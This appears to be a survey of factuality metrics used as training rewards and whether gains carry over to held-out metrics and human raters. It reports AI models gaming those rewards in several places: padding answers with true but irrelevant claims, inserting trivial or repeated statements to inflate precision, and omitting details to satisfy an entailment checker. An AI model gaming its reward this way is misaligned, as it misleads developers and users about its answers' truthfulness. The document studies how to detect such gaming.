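# Do gains from training on a factuality metric carry over to other metrics and to human judges?

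## How a factuality metric becomes a training signal

A factuality metric is a program that scores a language model's text by how much of it a body of evidence supports. Researchers first used these metrics to compare finished models, because checking by hand is slow and expensive. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) put the cost at about $4 for one short biography. Because a computer can produce the score on its own, the score can also serve as a training target, and several groups now train models to raise it. How useful this training is depends on whether the trained model's answers are also more truthful according to a different metric or a human judge.

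*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a high score on a factuality metric plainly would not carry over to human judges. The researchers were training a model at Meta against an automatic factuality score. Asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then made a long series of correct statements about immigration law. Under the metric, this counted as a detailed and very accurate answer, but it told the reader nothing about Wildes except his profession.

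The *training metric* is the automatic score that training maximises. A *held-out metric* is one that the developers use only for evaluation. When a model raises the training metric without improving what the metric is meant to measure, this is usually called *reward hacking*.

### Factuality, faithfulness and human judgement

A text is factual if it agrees with the world. Programs cannot check this directly, so in practice factuality means agreement with the evidence a search finds. Faithfulness, which much of the summarisation literature calls factual consistency, is agreement with a given document or set of passages.

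Min and colleagues give an example of a statement that is supported by a source but false. PerplexityAI, an assistant that searches before it answers, wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut director. This matches a sentence in Wikipedia, but a table in Wikipedia correctly lists only one award. Min and colleagues define their score as measuring whether a chosen source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true.

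A person's rating of truthfulness is a separate measurement. It depends on what the rater already knows, whether she looks anything up, how long she has been rating, and how confident the text sounds. People are the final users of the answers, so their ratings matter, but those ratings have errors too.

### Metrics that extract claims and look for evidence

FActScore set the pattern for scoring the factuality of long answers. A language model breaks the answer into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A retriever fetches Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a second model, the checker, uses them to label the claim "True" or "False". The score is the share of claims labeled true in each answer, averaged over the prompts that the evaluated model answered. Scoring whole sentences would be too coarse, since about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in the study mixed supported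 and unsupported information.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei et al., 2024), uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia and adds two steps after claim extraction. One rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. The other drops claims that are not relevant enough to check. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper that reviews SAFE, lists GPT-3.5-turbo as SAFE's language model.

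In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that both metrics extract every claim, including ones that nobody could verify, such as "I am 1000% better". Their metric, VeriScore, reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, and extracts only verifiable claims, worded to make sense on their own. It then searches Google using each claim as the query, and checks the claim against the titles and snippets of up to ten results. When three annotators compared the claims extracted by VeriScore and SAFE, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

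Two design choices in VeriScore matter a good deal once the metric becomes a target. Song and colleagues left out the relevance check, having found that SAFE's version also threw away verifiable claims. That is a sensible decision for comparing models that nobody has trained against the metric, but it means that no step in the pipeline marks down the answer about Leon Wildes. They also merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single label, "unsupported". In their human study of 320 claims, the search results supported 176, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. "Unsupported" therefore mostly means that the search found nothing decisive, and a true but obscure claim costs a model as much as an invented one. (The labels are far from arbitrary, all the same: VeriScore matched the consensus of two annotators on 84% of claims in an audit by Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality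 Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*.)

### Metrics that score a text against its source

Checking a summary, or an answer written from supplied passages, requires no search step because the evidence is already given. The metric only has to test for entailment, which means whether the text must be true if its source is true. Entailment models are classifiers that learn this relation from pairs of texts labelled as entailed, contradicted or neither.

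SummaC (Laban et al., 2022) splits the source and the summary into sentences and runs an entailment model on every source-summary pair. Its simplest version takes each summary sentence's highest entailment score against any source sentence, then averages these maxima. A three-sentence summary with maxima of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 scores 0.60. AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) uses longer chunks of the source and a model trained on several tasks, all recast as judging whether one text supports another. MiniCheck (Tang et al., 2024) is a small checker trained on synthetic examples, many of which require combining several facts from the source to verify a sentence.

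These metrics are inexpensive because they don't use a search engine, and Min and colleagues name the approach as an inspiration for their own. The metrics' weaknesses differ from VeriScore's. Scoring a summary sentence by its best-matching source sentence favours copying over synthesis, because a sentence that combines several source sentences may not fully match any one of them. Some wordings also raise the score regardless of content, and an entailment score doesn't detect errors in the source.

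### Precision, recall and F1@K

Claim-based metrics count the claims extracted from an answer (T) and how many of those claims the evidence supports (S). S is the answer's *detail level*, and S/T is its factual precision.

A model can raise its precision by writing less or by declining hard prompts, as Min and colleagues point out. SAFE therefore added a form of recall, min(1, S/K), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the number that counts as a complete answer. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), or zero if S is zero. For example, if an answer contains 30 claims, the evidence supports 12, and K is 20, then precision is 12/30 = 0.40, recall is 12/20 = 0.60, and F1@K is 0.48.

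Repairing that answer and padding it can both raise F1@K to 0.69. Deleting 15 of the 18 unsupported claims raises precision to 0.80 and leaves recall at 0.60. Keeping all 18 and adding eight true but irrelevant sentences about immigration law raises precision to 20/38 and recall to 1.

Papers also set K differently. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers in a domain, so K changes with the models being compared. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of *supported* claims instead. SAFE tied K to the answer lengths people prefer. *HalluLens* shows GPT-4 Turbo scoring 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Chen and colleagues consider K close to arbitrary and report S directly. F1@K scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when both papers call the metric VeriScore.

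### From a score to a change in the model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from fixed pairs of answers. The developers sample several answers to each prompt, score them all, and file a high scorer as "preferred" and a low scorer as "rejected". Chen and colleagues, in the DPO run they used as a baseline, drew ten answers per prompt and took the pair with the widest gap in precision, provided that the gap exceeded 0.1 and the lengths differed by no more than 10%. The length rule is there because leaving out false statements makes an answer shorter, and DPO will otherwise pick up on the shortness. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the loss is

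L = −log σ( τ · log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − τ · log[π(b)/π₀(b)] )

where π(a) is the probability of answer a under the model in training, π₀(a) is its probability under a frozen copy from the start of training, σ is the logistic function, and τ sets how closely training holds the model to that copy. The loss falls as probability moves from b towards a. Once the pairs exist, the metric has done its work; training never consults it again.

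Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the metric throughout training. At each step the model writes several new answers to a prompt, the metric scores them, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Four answers with precision 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 average 0.45, so their advantages are −0.25, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.25. The original method also divides by the group's standard deviation, but the variant that Chen and colleagues chose does not. The update makes the words of the last two answers more likely and those of the first two less likely, with a limit on how much any one step can change the model. Because the metric runs at every step, it has to be fast. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, and Chen and colleagues had to bring that below five seconds before they could use it as a reward.

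DPO and GRPO differ in how they allow reward hacking. In DPO, a flaw in the metric can do harm only through answers that were in the sample. In GRPO, the model keeps producing new kinds of answers during training, and if one exploits a flaw, the next update makes it more common.

To limit drift, GRPO recipes usually add a KL penalty, which is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π₀) between the trained model π and the starting model π₀. The divergence is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over answers y that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model favours answers that the starting model would rarely have given. Training then maximises the average score minus the penalty. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the exact optimum of this objective, in which the new probability of each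 answer is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(score/τ). With τ = 0.1, if one answer scores 0.2 above another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e², about 7.4, whether the 0.2 comes from better facts or from a checker's mistake.

### Why a measured gain may not transfer

Write the training metric as M = Q + e, where Q is the true quality of an answer and e is the metric's error. The gain from training is then

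ΔM = ΔQ + Δe

The metric's error depends on who wrote the text, so it does not cancel when two writers' scores are compared, as a constant bias would. In *FActScore*, one automatic checker, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model reading retrieved Wikipedia passages, gave ChatGPT's biographies 75.4%, while human annotators gave them 58.3%. It gave PerplexityAI's biographies 71.6%, and the annotators gave them 71.5%. From ChatGPT to PerplexityAI, precision as judged by the annotators rises by 13.2 points, but the checker's score falls by 3.8 because its error shrinks by 17.0.

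Min and colleagues report an error below 2% for better checkers than that one. But the 2% is the error in a model's overall score, using a checker suited to that model, and is weak evidence of accuracy on single claims. They also found that ChatGPT, used as a checker, errs mostly by accepting unsupported facts. Training in effect produces a new model, selected for whatever the checker accepts, so it is safer to assume that Δe is positive.

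A held-out metric H has an error of its own, and its gain is ΔQ plus the change in *that* error. If both metrics overrate the same things, H rises along with M even when Q has not moved. A toy model from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, lets one put numbers on this. Let true quality X and the training metric's error Z be independent and normally distributed. Among answers whose score X + Z lies c above average, true quality lies on average

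c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

above its own average. For a held-out metric X + W, whose error W is also normal and independent of X, the same calculation gives an apparent gain of

c · (Var(X) + Cov(Z, W)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If both variances are 1 and c is 2, the true gain is 1. A held-out metric whose errors are unrelated to the training metric's also shows a gain of 1. If the errors have a covariance of 0.5, the held-out metric shows a gain of 1.5, and if they are identical, it shows 2. Averaging over more prompts does not remove the excess, which is bias rather than noise.

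### Overoptimisation curves

In this toy model, more optimisation always brings some real improvement, but less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found a worse outcome in experiments with reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the judgements of one reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked its gold score.

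They did this by best-of-n sampling (write n answers, keep the one with the highest score) and by reinforcement learning. The gold score followed two different curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, counted from zero at the start. The distance d is the square root of KL(π‖π₀), so it measures how far optimisation has carried the model from where it began. α reflects how much true quality the early optimisation brings, and β how fast the return wears off; both come from fitting the data, separately for each method. (The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold there.)

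True quality peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, this is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance. The training metric keeps rising throughout. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the training metric still rises while true quality stalls or falls.

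Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model will keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which moves the peak in the gold score to a greater distance. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance, so it worked like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

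The "true" score in these experiments came from a model. The small reward models had learned from its labels and shared its GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as one reason the results might not transfer to real settings. Later work also uses a model for the true score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the truth. Aouad and colleagues use a 70-billion-parameter reward model and leave human preferences to future work. None of the three studies fitted a curve to a factuality metric. It seems reasonable to expect the same shape for VeriScore, a rise and then possibly a fall, but these studies don't show where its peak lies.

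### Ranking the tests by independence

A held-out test is more informative when it shares fewer errors with the training metric. The table lists the tests from least to most independent.

| Who or what checks the answers | What the check still shares with the training metric |
|---|---|
| The same pipeline with another model | Rules for extracting claims, the search engine, the treatment of missing evidence, blindness to relevance |
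| Another kind of metric | Often the evidence, and the blind spots common to language models |
| A metric that uses other evidence | Reliance on an automatic checker |
| Lay raters | Few mechanical flaws, but some weakness for fluent and confident prose |
| Experts in the subject | Least of all |

Chen and colleagues' main factuality evaluation is in the top row. They trained with Llama-3.3-70B extracting and checking the claims, then evaluated with VeriScore's original fine-tuned models. They call the result "partial evidence" against overfitting to one judge, which is about right, because changing the model can expose a quirk of Llama's, but the Leon Wildes answer would still have passed.

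Changing the evidence is in principle a stricter test, because a false claim then needs support from a second set of documents to pass, but how much stricter varies in practice. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google Search in SAFE with a Wikipedia retriever, and the new counts correlated with the old at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. At least on those prompts, the two sources mostly ranked answers alike, though the correlations don't show whether one source gave higher counts overall.

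Lay raters are hard to rank because they are more independent of the metric than automated tools are, but can be less accurate. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared annotators on pairs of long factual answers and found that AI annotators with access to checking tools agreed with the ground truth more often than people did. The paper suggests time limits and fatigue as reasons, and cites a finding by Hosking and colleagues that an assertive tone can skew the number of errors people perceive. The ranking still puts lay raters above the tools because careless mistakes unrelated to the metric average out over enough ratings, whereas an error the tools share with the metric remains no matter how many answers they score. The bias towards assertiveness does not average out, though, and it can lower the ratings of a model that has learned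 to hedge from factuality training.

Experts can draw on knowledge that isn't in the search results, and they can notice what an answer leaves out, which a count of supported claims doesn't measure. But experts are scarce and expensive, so expert studies tend to be small. A small study can expose a false gain, but it can just as easily miss a real one.

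## Biographies and medical answers trained on FActScore

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained small Llama models to raise FActScore and then paid people to check the answers. The checkers also found fewer errors after training, which is early evidence that a gain on a factuality metric can carry over to human judgement. A revised conference version (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) has larger test sets, and the figures below come from it unless the text names the first version.

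### From sampled answers to preference pairs

The models wrote one-paragraph biographies of well-known people and answered questions about common medical conditions, such as what the symptoms of a stroke are. Every person and condition had a Wikipedia page that FActScore used as evidence. Llama-1-7b, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, wrote ten biographies per person and six answers per medical question. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims from each response, a fine-tuned Llama model checked them, and the response's score was its factual precision.

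Tian and colleagues compared every pair of answers to the same prompt and marked the one with higher precision as preferred, discarding only ties. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so the 288 people in the training set yield at most 12,960 pairs. The 900 medical training questions, with 15 pairs each, yield at most 13,500. Tian and colleagues set no minimum gap in score and no limit on differences in length, both of which Chen and colleagues later used. A pair scoring 0.80 and 0.79 therefore counts as much as a pair scoring 0.90 and 0.30, and a short, safe answer beats a long one with a slightly higher share of errors. They first trained Llama to imitate the sampled answers (supervised fine-tuning), which produced the base model used in the comparisons, and then applied DPO on the pairs.

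A second variant doesn't use Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as what year Yo-Yo Ma was born, Llama-1-7b answers it 20 times, and a program groups the matching answers. The claim's score is either the share of answers in the largest group or the sum of the squared shares. If 70% of the answers are 1955 and 30% are 1953, the first score is 0.70 and the second is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Both rest on the assumption that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Neither score depends on which year the biography gave, so both reward biographies for covering subjects on which the model answers consistently.

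### Correct and incorrect facts before and after

The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer before and after training on FActScore, so that readers can check whether the models simply wrote less. Meta had already trained Llama-2-Chat on human preferences.

| Model and task | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.54 → 14.51 | 6.54 → 3.74 | 0.696 → 0.812 |
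| Llama-1, medical | 9.96 → 12.60 | 6.86 → 4.18 | 0.600 → 0.746 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 13.47 → 19.32 | 6.49 → 2.76 | 0.687 → 0.880 |
| Llama-2, medical | 10.68 → 13.29 | 6.22 → 2.97 | 0.627 → 0.809 |
| Llama-2-Chat, biographies | 21.41 → 20.02 | 6.30 → 4.38 | 0.774 → 0.821 |
| Llama-2-Chat, medical | 9.61 → 11.94 | 6.69 → 6.21 | 0.619 → 0.667 |

In the first four rows, errors fell by 39% to 57% while the number of correct facts went up, so these models did not raise their scores by saying less. The chat model improved less, and its biographies lost 1.4 correct facts along with 1.9 errors. Padding of the Leon Wildes kind probably doesn't explain the gains either, because GPT-3.5 removed irrelevant facts from the medical counts, and Tian and colleagues found that nearly every claim in the biographies was about the right person.

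The models trained on confidence test transfer between metrics, because FActScore was not used to train them (though GPT-3.5 extracts the claims for both metrics). Llama-1's precision on biographies rose from 0.696 to 0.819, slightly more than with training on FActScore itself. But the number of correct facts fell from 13.54 to 9.74, so the gain came partly from leaving things out. On medical questions, precision rose only to 0.668, but the number of correct facts also rose. For the chat model's medical answers, the gain was under one point, and the number of errors increased. These figures are for the largest-group score. Transfer from confidence to FActScore seems real, but it is uneven and can reduce detail.

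The size of the gains also calls for some caution. In the first version of Tian and colleagues' paper, the Llama-1 base model had a precision of 0.568 on biographies, with 12.16 incorrect facts per answer. In the revision, which tested 125 people instead of 59, the base model scored 0.696, with 6.54 incorrect facts per answer. The trained model scored 0.812 in both versions, so the gain shrank from 24.4 to 11.6 percentage points entirely because the base model's score rose.

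### What the human raters checked

The raters were workers on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and earned about $16 to $18 an hour. Each rater received a prompt, an answer and the title of the Wikipedia article to check it against, then counted the facts in the answer and how many were incorrect. They judged 25 answers each from Llama-1 before and after training on FActScore.

| Task and judge | Before | After | Gain |
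|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 0.669 | 0.921 | 0.252 |
| Biographies, human raters | 0.582 | 0.846 | 0.264 |
| Medical, FActScore | 0.534 | 0.806 | 0.272 |
| Medical, human raters | 0.662 | 0.838 | 0.176 |

If the human ratings are treated as true quality, each gain in the metric is the change in quality plus the change in the metric's error (ΔM = ΔQ + Δe). For biographies, the error barely changed (from +0.087 to +0.075), and the raters confirmed the whole gain. For medical answers, the error went from −0.128 to −0.032, so 9.6 of the 27.2 points gained came from the change in error, and the raters confirmed about two thirds of the gain. Training may have moved the wording closer to Wikipedia's, which would make true statements easier for the checker to match, or lay raters may have missed some of the base model's medical mistakes, but the ratings aren't enough to determine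 which.

With 25 answers per model, the direction of these results is much more certain than their size. If accuracy varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an assumed figure), the difference between two averages of 25 answers has a standard error of about 0.06. Both human-judged gains are around three standard errors or more, but the medical shortfall of 0.096 could easily be noise. The sample also seems favourable, since FActScore rose roughly twice as much on it as on the full test sets. The human-judged gain of 26 points on biographies is therefore a poor estimate of what people would find across the whole test set.

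The raters also used the same evidence as the metric, Wikipedia. Their counts can reveal a bad claim extraction, a failed retrieval or a mistaken checker, but not an error that also appears in Wikipedia. A rater who follows the instructions may well count a true statement as wrong because it is missing from the article. This is a serious limitation for the medical answers. Nobody with medical training read them, and the raters weren't asked whether an answer left out a warning sign or gave accurate advice that was unsafe for the patient.

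Tian and colleagues also had GPT-4 count the errors in each answer, and its average counts correlated strongly with FActScore's across six combinations of model and task. Because the correlation compares only six pairs of averages, it is little evidence that the two methods agree on single answers. It also uses the number of errors rather than the error rate, so a model that makes fewer claims looks better by both measures.

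On style, GPT-4's verdict was less favourable. It preferred the fluency of the FActScore-trained model over the base model's in only 33% of 100 comparisons, whereas the two confidence-trained models won 75% and 80%. In the first version, Tian and colleagues described simpler sentences and biographies that gave accurate facts out of chronological order. Their sample biography of the film-maker Greta Gerwig shows some of this. The trained model named the films *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* twice in five sentences. (It also gave her a Best Actress nomination for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not act in.)

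Tian and colleagues conclude that the gains do not come from exploiting the evaluation, and that their models show no "extreme reward overoptimization". The evidence supports this fairly well, but the training method partly explains the result, because DPO on at most 13,500 fixed pairs per task left little room for reward hacking. The result is good evidence about a small amount of offline training on 7-billion-parameter models, but much weaker evidence about online methods such as GRPO.

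### Raising precision with trivial claims

FActScore would give full marks to an answer that stated ten times that Joe Biden is a human, and so would a human rater who counts correct and incorrect facts. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite the FactTune work as a reason to ask whether gains like FactTune's are genuine, and measure how far such repetitive, trivial text can raise precision.

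They wrote a few sample biographies by hand, some full of trivial statements and others of repetition, and had Mistral-7B-Instruct produce more of each. They then fine-tuned models on the results so that the models would write this way when simply asked for a biography. Mistral's normal biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, while the trivial ones scored 83.0% and the repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2, a far weaker model, reached 82.2% with trivial claims but only 35.4% with repetition, presumably because a model must know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat it. Trivial claims also raised Mistral's score under SAFE, which searches the web instead of Wikipedia, from 61.7% to 84.8%.

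In another test, Jiang and colleagues deliberately damaged good biographies. GPT-3.5 made each supported claim false with a probability of one half, GPT-4o merged the claims back into a summary, and the researchers added sentences from the cheating models. With enough of these sentences, the damaged biographies scored higher than the clean ones.

Core, their remedy, is a filter that sits between claim extraction and checking. It picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight,

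maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if claim i stays and 0 if it goes,

on the condition that no two chosen claims entail each other in either direction. A repeated or paraphrased claim thus counts once. At least a set share of the chosen claims must also follow from the sentences that they came from, which guards against bad extractions. The weight measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only trivial things about the subject:

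w(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h)

Here h ranges over a list of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous", and a trained entailment model estimates the probability. A claim with P = 0.95 has a weight of 0.05, and one with P = 0.02 has a weight of 3.9. The filter drops any claim that a statement on the list implies. If a biography contains ten copies of "Biden is a human" and one false date, its ordinary precision is 10/11, or 91%. Core removes everything but the date, so precision falls to zero.

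With Core, Mistral's normal biographies scored 49.6%, the trivial ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%, so the damaged biographies no longer outscored the normal ones. GPT-2's trivial biographies fell below 1%. Core also lowers the scores of honest text, by varying amounts. Normal medical answers scored with SAFE, for example, fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. The basic filter doesn't remove irrelevant claims, since true statements about immigration law are both informative and distinct, but Jiang and colleagues describe a version that multiplies each claim's weight by a yes-or-no relevance judgement.

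Jiang and colleagues built their cheating models deliberately and did not rescore Tian's, so their results don't show that FactTune's models cheated. They do show that trivial claims can add 29 points to precision on biographies, well over twice the 11.6 points that Llama-1 gained from training. The Prolific study would not have caught such claims. The sample biographies, which are full of specific names and dates, and the limits of the offline method are better evidence that FactTune's models did not cheat. Jiang and colleagues also did not train a model to maximize the Core-adjusted score. A model trained that way might still learn tricks that the filter doesn't stop, and they say that the filter offers no guarantee.

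### Reward models that guess about unfamiliar facts

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to imitate FActScore, which was too slow and expensive for online reinforcement learning. One network splits an answer into facts, and another predicts whether each is true without searching for evidence. An answer earns 2 points for each fact predicted true and loses 3 for each predicted false. If the predictions are accurate, including a fact that has probability p of being true changes the score by 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average, so a model should include only facts with p above 0.6.

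The reward model has to judge facts it does not know. Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model gives unfamiliar examples the label that such examples usually had in its training data. They trained reward models on two sets of question-and-answer examples. In both sets, half of the familiar examples were correct, but the unfamiliar ones were all correct in one set and all incorrect in the other. On new unfamiliar questions, reward models trained on the first set drifted towards rating every answer correct, and those trained on the second drifted towards rating every answer incorrect.

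The source of the training examples affects how a reward model scores unfamiliar details. Kang and colleagues' standard reward model, built on Llama-2 7B, was trained on FActScore labels for answers by GPT-3.5. Those answers can contain true details that Llama-2 can't verify, so the reward model learns that unfamiliar details tend to be true. Their *conservative* reward model was trained on answers by Llama-2 itself. Those answers are mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar details a low score. Each reward model was trained on 10,000 labelled examples per task. Only the standard one greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar subjects.

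An overestimate rewards the model for inventing details, whereas an underestimate teaches it to leave out some true ones. Kang and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B with each reward model, using proximal policy optimisation, an online algorithm. In an earlier version of the paper (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), the share of true facts in biographies was 0.47 after supervised fine-tuning alone, 0.53 with the standard reward model and 0.64 with the conservative one. For plots of books and films, the figures were 0.45, 0.54 and 0.80. The conservative model's answers contained at least as many true facts as the fine-tuned model's, and far fewer false ones. They were vaguer on obscure subjects. For the television programme *Sam and Friends*, the fine-tuned model invented a yellow dog and his owner, while the conservative model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

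FActScore supplied both the labels for these reward models and the final evaluation. The comparison therefore measures how much of a gain in reward model score also appears in the metric used to train that model. Even on that same metric, the standard reward model produced a gain of only 6 points on biographies, compared with 17 for the conservative one. The comparison would not detect errors in FActScore itself, because they would affect both the labels and the evaluation.

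## Summaries trained on consistency metrics

The Prolific workers who checked medical answers for Tian and colleagues may have marked true statements as wrong because Wikipedia did not mention them. Judging a summary this way would be correct, because summaries are tested for faithfulness to the source article, and a detail the article does not support is an error even if it is true.

### An entailment model as the reward

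In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, to write one-sentence news summaries that an entailment classifier would accept. They used XSum, a set of about 200,000 BBC articles in which each article's opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. The opening sentence often contains information that the rest doesn't repeat, and earlier work found that the articles support only about 20% of these reference summaries. A model trained to imitate them therefore learns to add unsupported details.

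The classifier, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, reads the article and the finished summary and estimates P, the probability that the article entails the summary. The reward for a summary y is

(1 − α) · log P(y) − α · log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where the base model π₀ is T5 after ordinary training on XSum, and α sets the strength of the KL penalty. By the formula that Aouad and colleagues give for the optimum of such an objective, an ideally trained model would give each summary a probability proportional to π₀(y) · P(y)^((1 − α)/α). With α = 0.2 the exponent is 4, so a summary with P = 0.99 gains a factor of about 15 over one with P = 0.5. With α = 0.1 the exponent is 9 and the factor is about 470.

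Roit and colleagues trained a model at each setting. The weak-penalty model also sampled at a higher temperature, which makes its summaries more varied, so α is not the only difference. For comparison, they used the same classifier to filter the training data, removing the 40% of examples it rejected and training T5 on the rest in the ordinary way.

The held-out metric was Q², which generates questions from the summary and compares the summary's answers with the article's. Human raters also judged summaries of 100 articles. The table shows the results for the 11-billion-parameter models. All figures are percentages except length, which is the number of words and punctuation marks.

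| Model | Entailed (training metric) | Q² | Supported, by raters | Main idea, by raters | Concise, by raters | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.9 | 41.1 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| Filtered data | 74.5 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 20.7 |
| Strong penalty (α = 0.2) | 83.2 | 48.4 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 20.1 |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 94.7 | 54.8 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 17.7 |

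### What the raters confirmed

Eleven trained workers rated the summaries, with three rating each one. They answered yes-or-no questions and were told to answer "no" for any fault, however slight. They were much stricter than the classifier, finding only 56.6% of the weak-penalty model's summaries fully supported, while the classifier accepted 94.7%.

The weak-penalty model gained 30.7 points on the training metric and 29.3 with human raters, so the gain carried over almost completely. The classifier's scores were too high by 36.6 points before training and by 38.1 after. Because this error hardly changed, almost none of the gain came from it. An automatic score can therefore be badly wrong even when the gain it shows is about right.

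Milder uses of the classifier transferred less well to the raters. The strong-penalty model gained 19.2 points on the training metric and 11.7 with the raters, while filtering gained 10.6 and 4.0 points. If the models were overoptimised, stronger use of the classifier would transfer less well. Three trained models are too few to trace a curve, but for T5 at this size, true quality was apparently still rising at the strongest setting the raters judged.

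Roit and colleagues report margins of error of about 5 points either way for the share of supported summaries. These are too narrow because the calculation treats each model's 300 ratings as independent, though three raters judged each summary. If the three raters always agreed, the margins would be 9 or 10 points. In fact, they agreed fully on 60% of the examples. The weak-penalty model's gain is distinguishable from zero even with the wider margins, but the gain from filtering is not, even with the reported ones.

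Most of the errors that remained after training were ones the classifier could not detect. The raters rejected 39 of the weak-penalty model's 100 summaries by majority vote. In 28 of these, the error was local, usually an added name, number, place or job title. One summary correctly called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, but the article never gave his job. Most of these summaries had passed the classifier, and Roit and colleagues suspect that it relies on world knowledge as well as on the article. Further training against the same classifier would not remove such errors.

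### Shorter summaries with fewer details

The weak-penalty model's summaries were 18% shorter than the base model's. Roit and colleagues explain that the model learns to mention fewer details because every detail is a chance to be wrong. To see how this happens, they saved the strong-penalty model's summaries of 200 articles at regular intervals during training and examined 60 cases where the classifier's verdict changed from one checkpoint to the next, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or the reason for an arrest. In 13 it had replaced a specific detail with a broader one, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". In 16 cases it had changed the claim itself. (Some summaries changed in more than one way.)

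Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what readers lose. For these one-sentence summaries, the loss seems small. Raters judged that more of the weak-penalty model's summaries captured the article's main idea and that more were concise. But leaving things out helps a summary on the conciseness question, and the raters were not asked whether a useful secondary detail was missing, so a summary can omit why the police arrested someone and still pass all four questions.

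When Roit and colleagues trained three sizes of T5 with identical settings, the smallest, T5-Base (220 million parameters), hacked the reward by shrinking its summaries to half the length of the references. Its entailment score rose throughout. The two larger models kept their summaries at nearly the same length. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger base model gives a lower probability to such uninformative summaries, so the KL penalty does more to prevent them. *TrueBrief* (2026), a study of summarisation with other small models, also finds that faithfulness scores fall as summaries get longer, and therefore averages faithfulness with a score for completeness.

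### Preference pairs on which two metrics agree

Using a single flawed metric as the reward is risky, and combining several might cancel some of their errors. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) tried this with DPO in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. For each article, a model writes two summaries. One is the top result of beam search, which extends several promising partial sentences at once. The other is either the second-best beam search result or a greedy summary, built by choosing the most probable next word at each step. The two summaries share most of their wording, so a difference in score should reflect content more than style.

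Two metrics then compare the summaries. The first is a version of SummaC, the entailment metric, that combines sentence-level scores with a trained layer. The second, SBERTScore, represents sentences as vectors, finds the source sentence most similar to each summary sentence, and averages these similarities. A pair enters the training data only if both metrics score the same summary higher. The metrics disagreed on 27% to 37% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, compared with the 50% expected if each picked at random.

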